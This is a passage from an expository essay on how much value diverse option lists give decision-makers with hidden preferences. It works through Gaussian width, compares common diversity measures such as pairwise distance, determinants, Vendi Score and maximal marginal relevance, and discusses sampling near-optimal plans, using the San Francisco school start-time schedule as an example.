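$$e^{s\,\mathbb{E}[\max Z_i]}\le\mathbb{E}\big[e^{s\max Z_i}\big]\le\sum_{i=1}^m\mathbb{E}\big[e^{sZ_i}\big]=m\,e^{s^2/2}.$$

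The second step holds because the largest of several positive numbers cannot exceed their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by s gives a bound of (log m)/s + s/2, which is lowest at s = √(2 log m), where it equals √(2 log m).

This bound is convenient but loose. Mulgund (2026), in *Stochastic Domination of Gaussian Maxima*, found the exact ceiling. Let E_m be the expected maximum of m independent standard normal variables, which is the width of m unrelated options. The width of any m options is at most

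$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{m-1}}\;E_m,$$

and only a list on which every pair has a correlation of −1/(m − 1) reaches it. The arrowheads then form a regular simplex, the equivalent in any dimension of an equilateral triangle or a regular tetrahedron. Geometers had conjectured this, and the question is closely related to a problem in communication theory that goes back to a remark of Claude Shannon's, about which signals a receiver is least likely to confuse in a noisy channel.

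| Options, m | Width if unrelated, E_m | Highest possible width | √(2 log m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.564 | 0.798 | 1.177 |
| 3 | 0.846 | 1.036 | 1.482 |
| 5 | 1.163 | 1.300 | 1.794 |
| 10 | 1.539 | 1.622 | 2.146 |
| 20 | 1.867 | 1.916 | 2.448 |
| 100 | 2.508 | 2.520 | 3.035 |

Two opposite options are worth 41% more than two unrelated ones. With ten options, the best possible arrangement is worth only 5% more than unrelated options, and with a hundred, only 0.5% more. So an adviser recommending more than a few options has little reason to look for ones that oppose each other. Avoiding near-copies matters far more, because ten options with a correlation of 0.9 between every pair have a width of 0.487, less than that of two unrelated options.

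A follow-up, Mulgund's *Stochastic Domination of Gaussian Maxima by the Regular Simplex* (2026), strengthens the result from an average to a whole distribution. For any given threshold, the same arrangement also maximizes the chance that at least one hidden part exceeds it. The arrangement therefore suits a decision-maker who needs one option above a threshold as well as one who wants the highest average. Mulgund discloses that generative AI provided the key insights for this proof and states that he checked the mathematics himself. He has also published a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

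The table also shows diminishing returns from a longer list. Among unrelated options, the second adds 0.564 to the width, the third 0.282, the fourth 0.183 and the tenth only 0.054. Li and Zhu prove that the returns diminish under any policy with independent draws. Every draw comes from the same policy, so the tenth is as likely to be good as the third, but it adds value only if it beats the best of the previous nine.

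### What sigma does

We can now write the score as μ + σW, where W is the average width of the lists a policy produces. Li and Zhu show that when σ rises, the highest-scoring policy never has a smaller W or a higher μ than before.

To see why, let policy 1 have the highest score at σ₁ and policy 2 the highest at a larger σ₂. Each is at least as good as the other at its own σ:

$$\mu_1+\sigma_1W_1\ge\mu_2+\sigma_1W_2,\qquad \mu_2+\sigma_2W_2\ge\mu_1+\sigma_2W_1.$$

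Adding the two inequalities gives (σ₂ − σ₁)(W₂ − W₁) ≥ 0, so W₂ is at least W₁. The first inequality then requires μ₁ to be at least μ₂.

For an example, suppose the adviser can offer one of three pairs of houses. Each includes a house with a measured quality of 10. The second house is a near-copy of equal quality (r = 0.9), an unrelated house of quality 9.5, or a perfectly opposed house of quality 8.8. For two options, the exact set value has a known formula that needs no assumption about δ. Let d be the difference in quality, Y₁ − Y₂, and let θ = σ√(2(1 − r)) be the standard deviation of the difference between the hidden parts. Then

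$$\text{set value}=Y_2+d\,\Phi(d/\theta)+\theta\,\varphi(d/\theta),$$

where Φ and φ are the distribution function and the density of a standard normal variable. The table gives the score first and the exact set value second.

| Second house | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy, quality 10 | 10.09 / 10.09 | 10.18 / 10.18 | 10.36 / 10.36 |
| Unrelated, quality 9.5 | 10.03 / 10.10 | 10.31 / 10.35 | 10.88 / 10.90 |
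| Opposed, quality 8.8 | 9.80 / 10.06 | 10.20 / 10.34 | 11.00 / 11.07 |

The near-copy scores highest as a companion at σ = 0.5, the unrelated house at σ = 1, and the opposed house at σ = 2. A buyer with strong unmeasured tastes gains more from a real alternative than she loses in measured quality.

The score gets one of these choices wrong. At σ = 0.5, it puts the near-copy ahead by 0.06, although the unrelated house gives a slightly higher set value. The score uses the average of the two qualities, but a buyer picks the better house more often, so lists with unequal qualities are worth more than their scores. The mistake is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees the order of these two pairs only if their scores differ by more than 1 (with y₀ = 9.75, δ is 0.25). The errors for the unrelated house are between 0.02 and 0.07, far below the permitted 0.5. An adviser comparing a few fixed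 lists can avoid these errors by simulating Y + U directly.

### Why average correlation is the wrong measure

In the first two versions of their paper, Li and Zhu measured the value of variety by a simpler expression:

$$\sigma\sqrt{1-\bar\rho}\;E_m,$$

where ρ̄ is the average correlation between two independent draws from the policy. They added this to the average measured quality and called the result a lower bound on the set value.

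The expression is exact when every pair of options on a list has the same correlation ρ, zero or higher. Each Z_i then behaves like T + √(1 − ρ) S_i, where T is common to all the options and has mean zero and variance ρ, and the S_i are independent standard normal variables. T shifts every option equally, so it doesn't affect which one wins, and because its mean is zero, it adds nothing to the expected maximum. The expected maximum is therefore √(1 − ρ) times that of m independent standard normal variables, or √(1 − ρ) E_m.

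This formula requires the hidden parts to have a joint normal distribution. The earlier proof applied it to lists drawn at random, using the average correlation ρ̄ between the hidden parts in the first and second places. But those parts are not jointly normal, since their correlation varies from one draw to the next. One list may contain near-copies and another may contain opposites.

The bound already fails with two perfectly opposed options of equal measured quality, when the policy draws each with probability ½, m = 2 and σ = 1. Half the time the decision-maker sees the same option twice, and the width is 0. Otherwise she sees both, and the width is 0.798. The true gain is therefore 0.399. The average correlation is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, so the expression gives √1 × 0.564 = 0.564, which is 41% above the gain it is supposed to bound from below.

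For m = 2 this always goes the same way. Let r be the correlation between the two options that happen to come up. Jensen's inequality reverses for a curve that bends downwards, like the square root, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{\pi}}\right]\le\sqrt{\frac{1-\mathbb{E}[r]}{\pi}}=\sqrt{1-\bar\rho}\;E_2.$$

The last step uses E₂ = 1/√π. The left side is the true gain at σ = 1, so the old expression is an upper bound on the gain for two options. The two sides are equal only if r is the same for every pair the policy can draw.

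The same is true for three options, because the width of a set of three is half the sum of the widths of its three pairs. For long lists, even the upper bound can fail. For example, a policy might draw one particular option half the time and otherwise draw from a vast number of unrelated options. Two draws both land on the repeated option a quarter of the time, so the average correlation is 0.25. At m = 100, the old expression gives 0.866 × 2.508 = 2.17, but such a list typically contains about 51 different, unrelated options, and the true gain is about 2.25. The repeated option raises the average correlation by filling half the places, but in a list this long, losing those places reduces the gain only slightly.

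Averaging the correlations also hides differences between policies. A policy that spreads its draws over thousands of unrelated options has an average correlation of practically zero, as does the policy with two opposed options, so the old expression gives both the same value. With two draws, however, the first policy is worth 0.564 and the second 0.399. The current version of the paper avoids this problem by calculating the width of each list before averaging the widths.

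### What the adviser has to assume

The decomposition into quality and variety holds for almost any hidden part, but Gaussian width requires normal distributions. The restaurant example is a rough test of this assumption, since the hidden part of each dish can take only two values. If these are replaced with normal variables that have the same variances and correlations, the set value of F1 and M is 8.29 instead of 9.2. The approximation still ranks the four best pairs correctly and swaps only the two worst. That is reassuring for short lists, but the tails of the distribution matter more for longer ones. The best of m normal values grows roughly like √(2 log m), while the best of m values from the Pareto distribution with α = 2 grows like √m. An adviser who assumes normal tails when a few options are extraordinary will therefore undervalue long lists.

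Assuming a zero mean for the hidden part is safe if Y is the adviser's best estimate of an option's utility, but optimisation programs often use a cruder measure. In Atlanta, one program produced the map with the most even police workload, and the department rejected it because the boundaries ignored traffic constraints and cut off access to some highways. If maps with very even workloads tend to have awkward boundaries, their hidden parts average less than zero, and the adviser should lower Y for such maps before calculating the value of variety. Estimation errors cause a similar problem. An option may rank first partly because the adviser overestimated its utility, in which case its hidden part will tend to be negative.

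The kernel is the hardest input to supply because it describes hidden parts of the preferences, which the adviser has never observed. Two flats in the same building may have a correlation of 0.9 if the buyer's unspoken concern is street noise, but close to 0 if it is kitchen light. The value of offering both is about three times as high in the second case. Past choices can help, and the decision-maker's comparisons between options can refine the kernel's predictions, but the first list depends on the adviser's judgement of what makes two options similar.

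A simple-looking kernel can contain a strong assumption about how similar two options are. For the Atlanta simulations, Li and Zhu used an exponential kernel with h = 0.5 and measured the distance between two maps by counting the entries that differ in their tables of zone assignments. Moving one neighbourhood to another zone changes two entries, so the correlation drops to exp(−4), or about 0.02. Two maps that a police chief could barely tell apart are therefore treated as almost unrelated. The simulations cannot show whether this is realistic, because Li and Zhu generated the police department's hidden preferences from a kernel of the same form.

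## Which measures of diversity track what the decision-maker gains?

Designers rarely model the correlations between hidden preferences. More often, they reward lists that score well on a chosen diversity formula. According to *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024), the average distance between pairs is popular for recommender systems, image generators and programs that design molecules. A diversity formula helps the decision-maker if it ranks lists of equal measured quality by their set value. When the hidden parts are normally distributed, this is the same as ranking the lists by Gaussian width, which is the expected value of the best hidden part in units of σ.

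### Distances between options

Suppose each option is a point on a line from 0 to 1, and all have the same measured quality. Compare the evenly spaced list {0, 0.5, 1} with {0, 0.05, 1}, which contains two near-copies.

The *sum of pairwise distances* is 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2 for the even list and 0.05 + 0.95 + 1 = 2 for the list with near-copies. It is 2 wherever the middle option lies, because the two shorter distances add up to the longest. The *mean pairwise distance* is this sum divided by the number of pairs, so it also ties. The *sum of squared distances* is 1.5 for the even list and 1.905 for the list with near-copies, because squaring gives more weight to one long distance than to two half as long. The *smallest pairwise distance* is 0.5 for the even list and 0.05 for the list with near-copies.

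To compare these with the width, take any three numbers. Their three absolute differences add up to twice the gap between the largest and the smallest. Normal variables with mean zero behave the same way when all their signs are reversed, so the expected smallest value is minus the expected largest, and the expected gap is twice the width. The expected absolute differences therefore add up to four times the width:

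$$w=\frac14\sum_{i<j}\mathbb{E}|Z_i-Z_j|=\frac12\sum_{i<j}\sqrt{\frac{1-r_{ij}}{\pi}}.$$

With the kernel exp(−distance), the even list has a width of 0.578 and the list with near-copies has a width of 0.507. With the smoother kernel exp(−distance²/2), the widths are 0.370 and 0.357. The even list has the larger width under both kernels, but the gap is much smaller under the smoother one, where the two ends alone reach 0.354. This is because the smoother kernel makes a person's opinion of the middle option easy to predict from her opinions of the ends.

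Of the three measures, squared distance tracks the decision-maker's gain worst. In the second version of their paper, Li and Zhu proved that the expected squared distance between two draws from an interval is highest when the policy puts probability ½ on each end. For the interval from 0 to 1, let μ be the mean of a draw A.

1. For two independent draws, E[(A₁ − A₂)²] = 2 Var(A).
2. Since A lies between 0 and 1, A² is at most A. So Var(A) = E[A²] − μ² is at most μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ), a case of the Bhatia–Davis inequality.
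3. μ(1 − μ) is at most ¼, so the expected squared distance is at most ½.

Reaching ½ requires μ = ½ and A² = A on every draw, so A can only be 0 or 1. An adviser who follows this measure and draws ten options will show about five copies of each endpoint. The two endpoints are best for some kinds of preferences, but the measure leads to them whatever the preferences are.

Unsquared distance has a similar weakness in two dimensions. Mironov and Prokhorenkova place 16 points in a unit square. Putting four points at each corner gives an average pairwise distance of 0.91, the highest possible, while an even four-by-four grid gives 0.71. The grid includes all four corners and twelve other points, so at equal measured quality its set value is at least as high under any kernel.

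Part of the trouble is the choice of distance. If we again draw the options as arrows, the distance between two arrowheads is √(2(1 − r)). By the formula above, the width of three options is proportional to the sum of these distances. So if the adviser measures distance between arrowheads, the mean pairwise distance ranks lists of two or three options correctly.

Even then, the sum of pairwise distances can rank sets of four options differently from their width. A set with two copies each of two perfectly opposed options has a sum of 8 and a width of 0.798. A set of four options with a correlation of 0.2 between every pair has a smaller sum, 7.59, but a larger width, 0.921.

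Li and Zhu give a condition that rules out this conflict. If every pair of arrowheads on one list is at least as far apart as the matching pair on another, the first list's width is at least as large. So a measure that increases with every distance can misrank two lists only when some pairs are farther apart on the first list and others are farther apart on the second.

The smallest distance depends only on the closest pair. If a list has nine unrelated options and a copy of one of them, its smallest distance is 0, but its width is still 1.485. Ten options with a correlation of 0.9 between every pair score better on smallest distance but have a width of only 0.487. The measure helps prevent near-copies, but it is poor for comparing lists that already contain some.

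### Determinants and entropy

Some programs start from a similarity matrix, a table with a 1 for each option's similarity to itself and the correlations r_ij everywhere else. Its *determinant* is the squared volume of the box that the arrows span. For two options it is 1 − r², and for three it is

$$1+2r_{12}r_{13}r_{23}-r_{12}^2-r_{13}^2-r_{23}^2.$$

A *determinantal point process* draws a set at random with probability proportional to this determinant. Programs that search for the single best set usually maximise the determinant's logarithm, which ranks sets in the same order. Mironov and Prokhorenkova note that recommender systems usually include relevance scores in the matrix too.

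For normally distributed hidden parts, the determinant is the product of the shares of variance that each option's predecessors in the list leave unexplained, whatever the order of the list. It is therefore larger when the hidden parts are harder to predict from one another, whether or not the options are real alternatives. Two options with a correlation of −0.9 have the same determinant as two with a correlation of 0.9, 0.19, but their widths are 0.778 and 0.178. Two perfectly opposed options have the largest width possible for a pair, but their determinant is 0.

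The determinant can also misrank lists when all the correlations are positive. Mironov and Prokhorenkova give an example of three options with similarities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. Raising the 0.2 to 0.3 makes two of the options more alike, so measured diversity should fall. The width does fall, from 0.585 to 0.569, but the determinant rises from 0.278 to 0.312. This happens because both options resemble the third, which by itself would imply a correlation of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 between them. The determinant is highest at 0.42, where neither option helps predict the other once the third is known.

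*Entropy* measures how evenly a total is divided. For shares s_i that add up to 1, it is −Σ s_i log s_i. The Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng proposed in 2023, divides the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix of m options by m, so that they add up to 1, and raises e to the power of their entropy. The result runs from 1 for identical options to m for unrelated ones, so people can read it as an effective number of different options.

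Like the determinant, the Vendi Score treats an option's opposite as if it were a copy, because reversing an arrow leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. In another of Mironov and Prokhorenkova's examples, three arrows in a plane point at angles of 0, 0.6 and 2.0 radians. When the third turns 0.1 radians further away from the other two, the Vendi Score falls from 1.941 to 1.916, while the width rises from 0.711 to 0.736.

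The table applies these measures to the two lists on the line. A higher number means more diversity in every row.

| Measure | {0, 0.5, 1} | {0, 0.05, 1} |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of distances | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of squared distances | 1.5 | 1.905 |
| Smallest distance | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| **Kernel exp(−distance)** | | |
| 1 minus average correlation | 0.473 | 0.431 |
| Determinant | 0.400 | 0.081 |
| Vendi Score | 2.27 | 1.90 |
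| Gaussian width | 0.578 | 0.507 |
| **Kernel exp(−distance²/2)** | | |
| 1 minus average correlation | 0.209 | 0.253 |
| Determinant | 0.019 | 0.0006 |
| Vendi Score | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| Gaussian width | 0.370 | 0.357 |

Under the smoother kernel, average correlation and the Vendi Score both rank the list with near-copies first. Average correlation is equivalent to average squared distance, because the squared distance between two arrowheads is 2(1 − r). The determinant ranks the lists correctly but exaggerates the difference between them. It is about 31 times higher for the even list, whose width is only 4% larger. An adviser who adds a determinant to measured quality has no natural way to weight it, whereas σ times the width is already in units of utility.

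Mironov and Prokhorenkova ask that a measure of diversity rise whenever any distance between options grows, fall when a duplicate replaces a distinct option, and change continuously. None of the existing measures they checked has all three properties. They constructed two that do, but both are NP-hard to compute, which in practice rules them out for long lists. *An axiomatic approach to diversity* (2011) had reported similar problems with a different set of four axioms. Every earlier method it examined seemed to fail one of the first two axioms, and some measures that satisfied all four still gave odd results.

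Gaussian width comes close to meeting Mironov and Prokhorenkova's requirements for a diversity measure, though it isn't among the measures they list. It is continuous, and replacing a duplicate with a distinct option always raises it, because some decision-makers will like the new option best. It never falls when options move apart, but the requirement is that it rise. It also doesn't solve their problem, because they want a measure that accepts any table of distances, and some tables correspond to no possible set of correlations.

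### Categories

If options fall into categories, the simplest measure is *coverage*, the number or share of categories with at least one option on the list. *An Axiomatic Approach for Result Diversification* (Gollapudi and Sharma, 2009) uses a version for search engines in which a page can belong partly to several topics. A topic counts as covered when the results' combined probability of being about it passes a threshold.

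Coverage equals set value when the decision-maker wants exactly one category, any option from it gives her a utility of 1, and the adviser weights each category by the probability that she wants it. The covered weight is then the probability that the list contains something she wants. Without the weights, a category that almost nobody wants counts as much as the most popular one.

When options are unreliable, a list that covers more genres can also be less likely to satisfy the viewer. Suppose a viewer wants romance with probability 0.7, action with probability 0.25 and a documentary with probability 0.05, and each film in the genre she wants has an independent 0.5 probability of satisfying her. A list with one film of each genre satisfies her with probability 0.5. Replacing the documentary with a second romance film reduces the number of genres covered from three to two, but raises that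 probability to 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.65.

The entropy of the genre shares is highest when all genres have equal shares, and it does not depend on which genre has the larger share. In the earlier example with exponential values, the best list had seven romance films and three action films, with a set value of 2.365. Three romance films and seven action films have the same entropy but a set value of 2.061. An even split has the highest entropy but a set value of 2.283.

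The Kullback-Leibler divergence behind Steck's calibrated lists tracks set value better, because it compares the list's shares with what the viewer is likely to want. For exponential values, Peng and colleagues approximated set value by the sum of p_t log(a_t). For lists of a given length, this sum equals a constant minus the divergence of the list's shares from the probabilities, so a better-calibrated list has a higher set value in that model, at least approximately.

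### Maximal marginal relevance

Search engines need to combine diversity with quality. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed a simple rule for this, *maximal marginal relevance*. The program builds the list one result at a time. If S is the list so far and q the user's query, it next adds the result a with the highest value of

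$$\lambda\,\mathrm{Sim}_1(a,q)-(1-\lambda)\max_{b\in S}\mathrm{Sim}_2(a,b).$$

Sim₁ measures how relevant a result is to the query, and Sim₂ measures how similar two results are. At λ = 1 the rule ranks by relevance alone, and at λ = 0 by novelty alone. Carbonell and Goldstein suggest starting a search at about 0.3 to see a broad range of results, then refining the query and moving to about 0.7. In their pilot study, four of five undergraduates chose the rule over plain relevance ranking for a final search task. This result is encouraging, but the sample is too small to settle the value of λ.

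In *On the Mathematical Relationship between Expected n-call@k and the Relevance vs. Diversity*, Lim, Sanner and Guo (2016) derive λ from what the user needs. They assume that she is satisfied if at least n of the k results are relevant. Her query has an unobserved subtopic, and a result is relevant if it is about that subtopic. An extra result therefore changes whether she is satisfied only if it is relevant and exactly n − 1 of the earlier results are.

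When n = 1, success means finding at least one relevant result. If each result covers a single subtopic, adding a result raises the chance of success by the probability that the user wants its subtopic, or by nothing if an earlier result already covers it. This gain equals the new result's relevance minus its largest similarity to an earlier result, provided that two results on the same subtopic have a similarity equal to the probability that the user wants that subtopic, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0. Maximal marginal relevance uses this difference when λ = ½, which gives relevance and similarity equal weight. If the user finds each option either useful or useless, the chance of success is also the set value, so under these assumptions maximal marginal relevance adds the option that increases set value most.

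For general n, Lim and colleagues count terms. If j of the results chosen so far are relevant, they find that the relevance term occurs C(j, n − 1) times and the similarity term C(j, n) times, where C(j, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from j. These counts add up to C(j + 1, n), and dividing by that gives

$$\lambda=\frac{n}{j+1}.$$

Setting j approximately equal to n, since the objective aims for n relevant results, gives λ = n/(n + 1). For any list length, λ is ½ for someone who needs one relevant result, ⅔ for two and 0.9 for nine. This increase with n agrees with the film example, in which a viewer who watched more of the list needed less variety.

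The exact numbers for n above 1 are less reliable. The derivation restricts each subtopic's probability to 0 or 1, which, taken literally, means that the adviser already knows what the user wants. The formula also adds to the score when the user gains nothing. If she needs two relevant results and already has two, a third on the same subtopic cannot raise her chance of success, but at λ = ⅔ it still scores a third of its relevance.

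A fixed weight on similarity has another problem when options differ by degree. With σ = 2 points, reducing the correlation between two equally good houses from 1 to 0.9 adds 0.36 points, but reducing it from 0.1 to 0 adds only 0.06. If similarity means correlation, maximal marginal relevance rewards both changes equally, so it undervalues the step from an exact copy to a slightly different option.

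### What the axioms rule out

Gollapudi and Sharma looked for general principles instead of a particular formula. They consider functions that score a set of documents from each document's relevance and the distance between each pair, and they propose eight axioms:

- *Scale invariance*: multiplying all relevances and distances by the same positive number does not change the best set.
- *Consistency*: the best set stays best if its members become more relevant and farther apart, while other documents become less relevant and all other distances shrink.
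- *Richness*: with suitable relevances and distances, any set can be the best one.
- *Stability*: the best set of k documents is part of the best set of k + 1.
- *Independence of irrelevant attributes*: a set's score does not depend on the relevance of documents outside it or on the distances between them.
- *Monotonicity*: adding a document never lowers the score.
- *Strength of relevance*: the score responds to relevance.
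- *Strength of similarity*: the score responds to distance.

Gollapudi and Sharma's Theorem 1 states that no function satisfies all eight axioms. The proof starts with a unique best set of k + 1 documents. By stability, this set is the best k documents plus one more, x. The proof then repeatedly moves an excluded document y farther from the best k and halves all relevances and distances. They argue that the set with x must remain the best, yet its score falls while the score of the set with y rises until the two are equal. The printed argument has a gap because it relies on the consistency axiom to move y away, but that axiom as stated only lets excluded documents come closer. They left open whether the result holds for distances that obey the triangle inequality.

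By their account, adding up relevance and pairwise distances (*max-sum*) satisfies every axiom except stability. Adding the lowest relevance to the smallest distance (*max-min*) fails stability and consistency. Max-min must also fail monotonicity, although they don't say so, because adding a document can never raise a minimum. Their third objective gives each document a bonus for its average distance from the whole collection and fails only consistency. But this bonus doesn't depend on what else is on the list, so the list can include two identical outliers.

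Set value also violates stability. Suppose three tastes are equally likely. Each taste has a specialist dish worth 10 to people with that taste and nothing to others. A compromise dish is worth 8 to people with the second or third taste. The best pair is the compromise and the first specialist, with a set value of 26/3, or about 8.67. The best three dishes are the three specialists, with a set value of 10, which leaves out the compromise.

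Stability is useful for a page of search results, where some people stop reading early, but not for someone who sees the whole list at once. Gollapudi and Sharma suggest studying weaker versions of this axiom. They also note that an earlier objective, which maximises the chance that a user finds at least one relevant document, violates stability and independence of irrelevant attributes. That objective is set value for options that either satisfy the decision-maker or don't, so a formula that meets more of the axioms may serve the decision-maker less well.

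They tested their three objectives on 1,000 ambiguous titles from Wikipedia, choosing ten results for each title from a search engine's top 30. The new lists were more diverse than the search engine's top ten for about three quarters of the titles, and max-min did best overall. In a separate test on products, the search engine's top ten for "cd player" included seven Sony models, and max-sum reduced these to four and added JVC, Pioneer and Yamaha. They did not measure whether people found a better result in either test.

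### Diversity as the attributes a set covers

Economists came to the subject through conservation, where a government cannot save every species. Weitzman (1992), in *On Diversity*, built the diversity of a set recursively from distances. Writing d(a, T) for the distance from a to the nearest member of T,

$$D(S)=\max_{a\in S}\big[D(S\setminus\{a\})+d(a,S\setminus\{a\})\big].$$

If a single option has a diversity of 0, the even list on the line scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and the list with near-copies scores 1 + 0.05 = 1.05, so D ranks them in the same order as the width does. But a new option can add more to D when the list already has more options. Adding the option at 1 to a list with only the option at 0.5 raises D by 0.5, but adding it to {0, 0.5} raises D by 1. This cannot happen with set value, because adding options to a list never increases the amount by which a new option improves on the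 best one. With the kernel exp(−distance), the corresponding gains in width are 0.354 and 0.224.

*What to preserve* notes that the theory allows a planner to add direct benefits to the value of diversity, which gives an objective of the same form as quality plus width. The planner still has to decide how much a unit of distance is worth.

Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, instead define the diversity of a set as the total value of the attributes that at least one member has. If two species in the set are both mammals, the value of being a mammal counts only once. Weighted coverage of categories is the special case in which each option has a single attribute.

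Set value has exactly this form if we choose the right attributes. For the four dishes, each attribute is a level of utility to one kind of guest, and its weight is the probability of that kind of guest times the increase in utility over the next lower level.

| Attribute | Weight | Dishes that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Worth at least 5 to a fish lover | 0.6 × 5 = 3.0 | F1, F2, C |
| Worth at least 9 to a fish lover | 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 | F1, F2 |
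| Worth 10 to a fish lover | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | F1 |
| Worth at least 5 to a meat lover | 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 | C, M |
| Worth 8 to a meat lover | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 | M |

F1 and M have all five attributes, for a total weight of 9.2. F1 and C have all but the last, for a total of 8.0, and F1 and F2 have only the first three, for a total of 6.0. These totals match the set values in the restaurant example. The construction works for any nonnegative utilities, because a list gives someone a utility of at least x exactly when one of its options does. If some utilities are negative, adding a large enough constant to all of them makes them nonnegative without changing the ranking.

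Distances between pairs contain less information than this. Suppose half of all people like each of three options, and a quarter like both options in any pair. The share who like all three can still be anywhere from 0% to 25%. The share who like at least one is 3 × ½ − 3 × ¼ plus the share who like all three, so it ranges from 75% to 100%. Every pairwise measure gives these lists the same score. Normally distributed hidden parts avoid this problem only because their pairwise correlations determine the whole joint distribution.

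## When is it right to draw options uniformly from the good ones?

To offer variety without choosing a diversity formula, planners can collect the plans whose measured quality is close to the best and show the decision-maker a sample of them. Giving every plan the same chance of selection is the best way to draw the sample only under particular assumptions about the hidden part of people's preferences, even though it seems neutral.

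### Near-optimal plans in practice

In *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* (1979), Brill argued that planning models leave out so much that the best plan may be one they rate as inferior. He wanted planners to use models to generate alternatives and stimulate ideas. In *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (1982), Brill, Chang and Hopkins observed that planning problems often have many solutions that are drastically different as plans but nearly equal in measured quality Y. Some may be much better than others on the issues the model omits, which make up the hidden part U.

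The approach took its name from the 1982 paper, and energy planners now use it widely. They first find the cheapest energy system that meets demand, then explore systems that cost slightly more. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025), for instance, counts every design within 10% of the lowest cost as near-optimal. According to *G-ORACLE* (2026), Neumann and Brown found that the near-optimal designs for a renewable European power system include a wide range of technologies, which leaves policymakers considerable freedom.

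*Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* (Delarue, Lian and Martin, 2026) applied the idea to school start times in San Francisco. Start times affect transport costs because one bus can serve several schools if they start at different times. They also affect teenagers' sleep, parents' working hours and after-school programmes, which are harder to model.

An earlier attempt in Boston had failed, according to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue teaches. The Boston School Committee voted unanimously for an optimised schedule, but the district shelved it two weeks later after an outcry. For San Francisco, the researchers looked for schedules that were good enough rather than the single best one. They used a simpler approximation of transport costs, which let them compute a schedule in tens of seconds instead of the 30 minutes it had taken in Boston. This narrowed the possibilities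 to a few thousand good schedules, which policymakers explored with a spreadsheet tool by ticking the constraints they cared about.

The district chose a schedule with three start times (7:50, 8:40 and 9:30) and introduced it at all 133 schools in 2021. It saves more than $5 million a year on transport. Delarue and colleagues surveyed about 27,000 parents and staff in 2022, and INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that a majority approved of the changes.

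This is good evidence that a district can use near-optimal alternatives to reach a decision that lasts. It is weaker evidence of why the process worked. San Francisco was under legal pressure to change its start times, and because its schools were teaching online when it chose the new schedule, families had less of a routine to lose than in Boston. The study also doesn't compare uniform sampling with other ways of choosing alternatives. Li and Zhu describe its schedules as uniform draws from the near-optimal solutions, while Lian, in an earlier abstract, mentions a method for generating "diverse, near-optimal solutions".

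### The uniform policy and its condition

The *near-optimal set* contains every option whose measured quality is within ε of the best:

$$N_\varepsilon=\Big\{a:\;Y(a)\ge \max_b Y(b)-\varepsilon\Big\}.$$

The *uniform policy* on this set draws each option with probability 1/|N_ε|, where |N_ε| is the number of options in the set. If the options form a continuous range, the policy gives equal probability to intervals of equal length. A larger ε admits more varied options but also worse ones.

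All the measured qualities in the set lie within ε/2 of the midpoint between the highest and the lowest. The earlier decomposition of set value into quality and variety, applied with δ = ε/2, therefore has an error of at most ε. If σ is much larger than ε, the adviser can treat the options as equally good and concentrate on the hidden part. Theorem 2 in the current version of Li and Zhu's paper describes the best policy when only the hidden part matters.

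They first show that mixing two policies is never worse than the average of the two. Take one decision-maker, and let F(x) be the probability that a single draw has a hidden part of at most x for her. All m independent draws then have hidden parts of at most x with probability F(x)^m. If her hidden parts lie between L and H, the best of the m draws averages

$$L+\int_L^{H}\big[1-F(x)^m\big]\,dx.$$

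For a half-and-half mixture of two policies, F(x) is the average of the two policies' values. Because 1 − F^m is concave in F, the mixture does at least as well as the two policies do on average. The same holds after averaging over all possible decision-makers.

This makes it easy to check whether a policy is optimal. Because the objective bends downwards, a policy that no small change can improve is the best one overall. Starting from the uniform policy, shift a little probability from option b to option a. To first order, the average width changes in proportion to φ(a) − φ(b), where

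$$\varphi(a)=\mathbb{E}\big[w(a,A_2,\dots,A_m)\big],\qquad A_2,\dots,A_m\ \text{drawn uniformly}.$$

Here φ(a) is the average width of a list that contains a and m − 1 uniform draws. If it is higher for a than for b, the shift helps. The uniform policy is therefore optimal exactly when

$$\varphi(a)=c\quad\text{for every option } a,$$

where c is a constant. This is the condition in Li and Zhu's Corollary 1. In words, every option must add the same expected amount to a set drawn uniformly.

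### Options with interchangeable hidden parts

The condition holds when the hidden parts are *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping the options' labels leaves their joint distribution unchanged. No option can then add more than another. Normally distributed hidden parts are exchangeable when every pair has the same correlation, but the argument relies on symmetry, so it works for other distributions too.

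With two draws from unrelated options, the gain is 0.564σ if the draws differ and zero if they are the same. They differ with probability 1 − Σπ(a)², which is highest when all the probabilities π(a) are equal. So in this case, uniform sampling helps only by making repeats less likely. An adviser who writes a fixed list could do slightly better by picking any m different options.

Options can also be equivalent without being equally similar to one another. Suppose a council offers residents a choice of paint colours for a bridge, and the correlation between two hues depends only on the angle between them on a colour wheel. Every hue then has the same pattern of neighbours, so φ(a) is the same for all of them and the uniform policy is optimal, even if tastes vary smoothly from one hue to the next.

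In the second version of their paper, Li and Zhu interpreted the case of unrelated options as advice for highly uncertain environments, where it "may be prudent to diversify options equally". This confuses not knowing what people think of the options with knowing that their opinions of different options are unrelated. If two bus schedules differ at only one school, people's opinions of them are probably very similar, even if the adviser doesn't know what those opinions are. Exchangeability is a reasonable default when the adviser cannot tell the options apart, but an adviser who can see what each option contains needs another reason to assume it.

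### Options along a range

Many near-optimal plans differ in degree, for example in how much of a region's electricity comes from wind. Suppose the plans form a range from −q to q with equal measured quality. Plans at the ends have neighbours on only one side, so on average they are further from the other plans than central plans are. The uniform policy therefore usually fails the condition.

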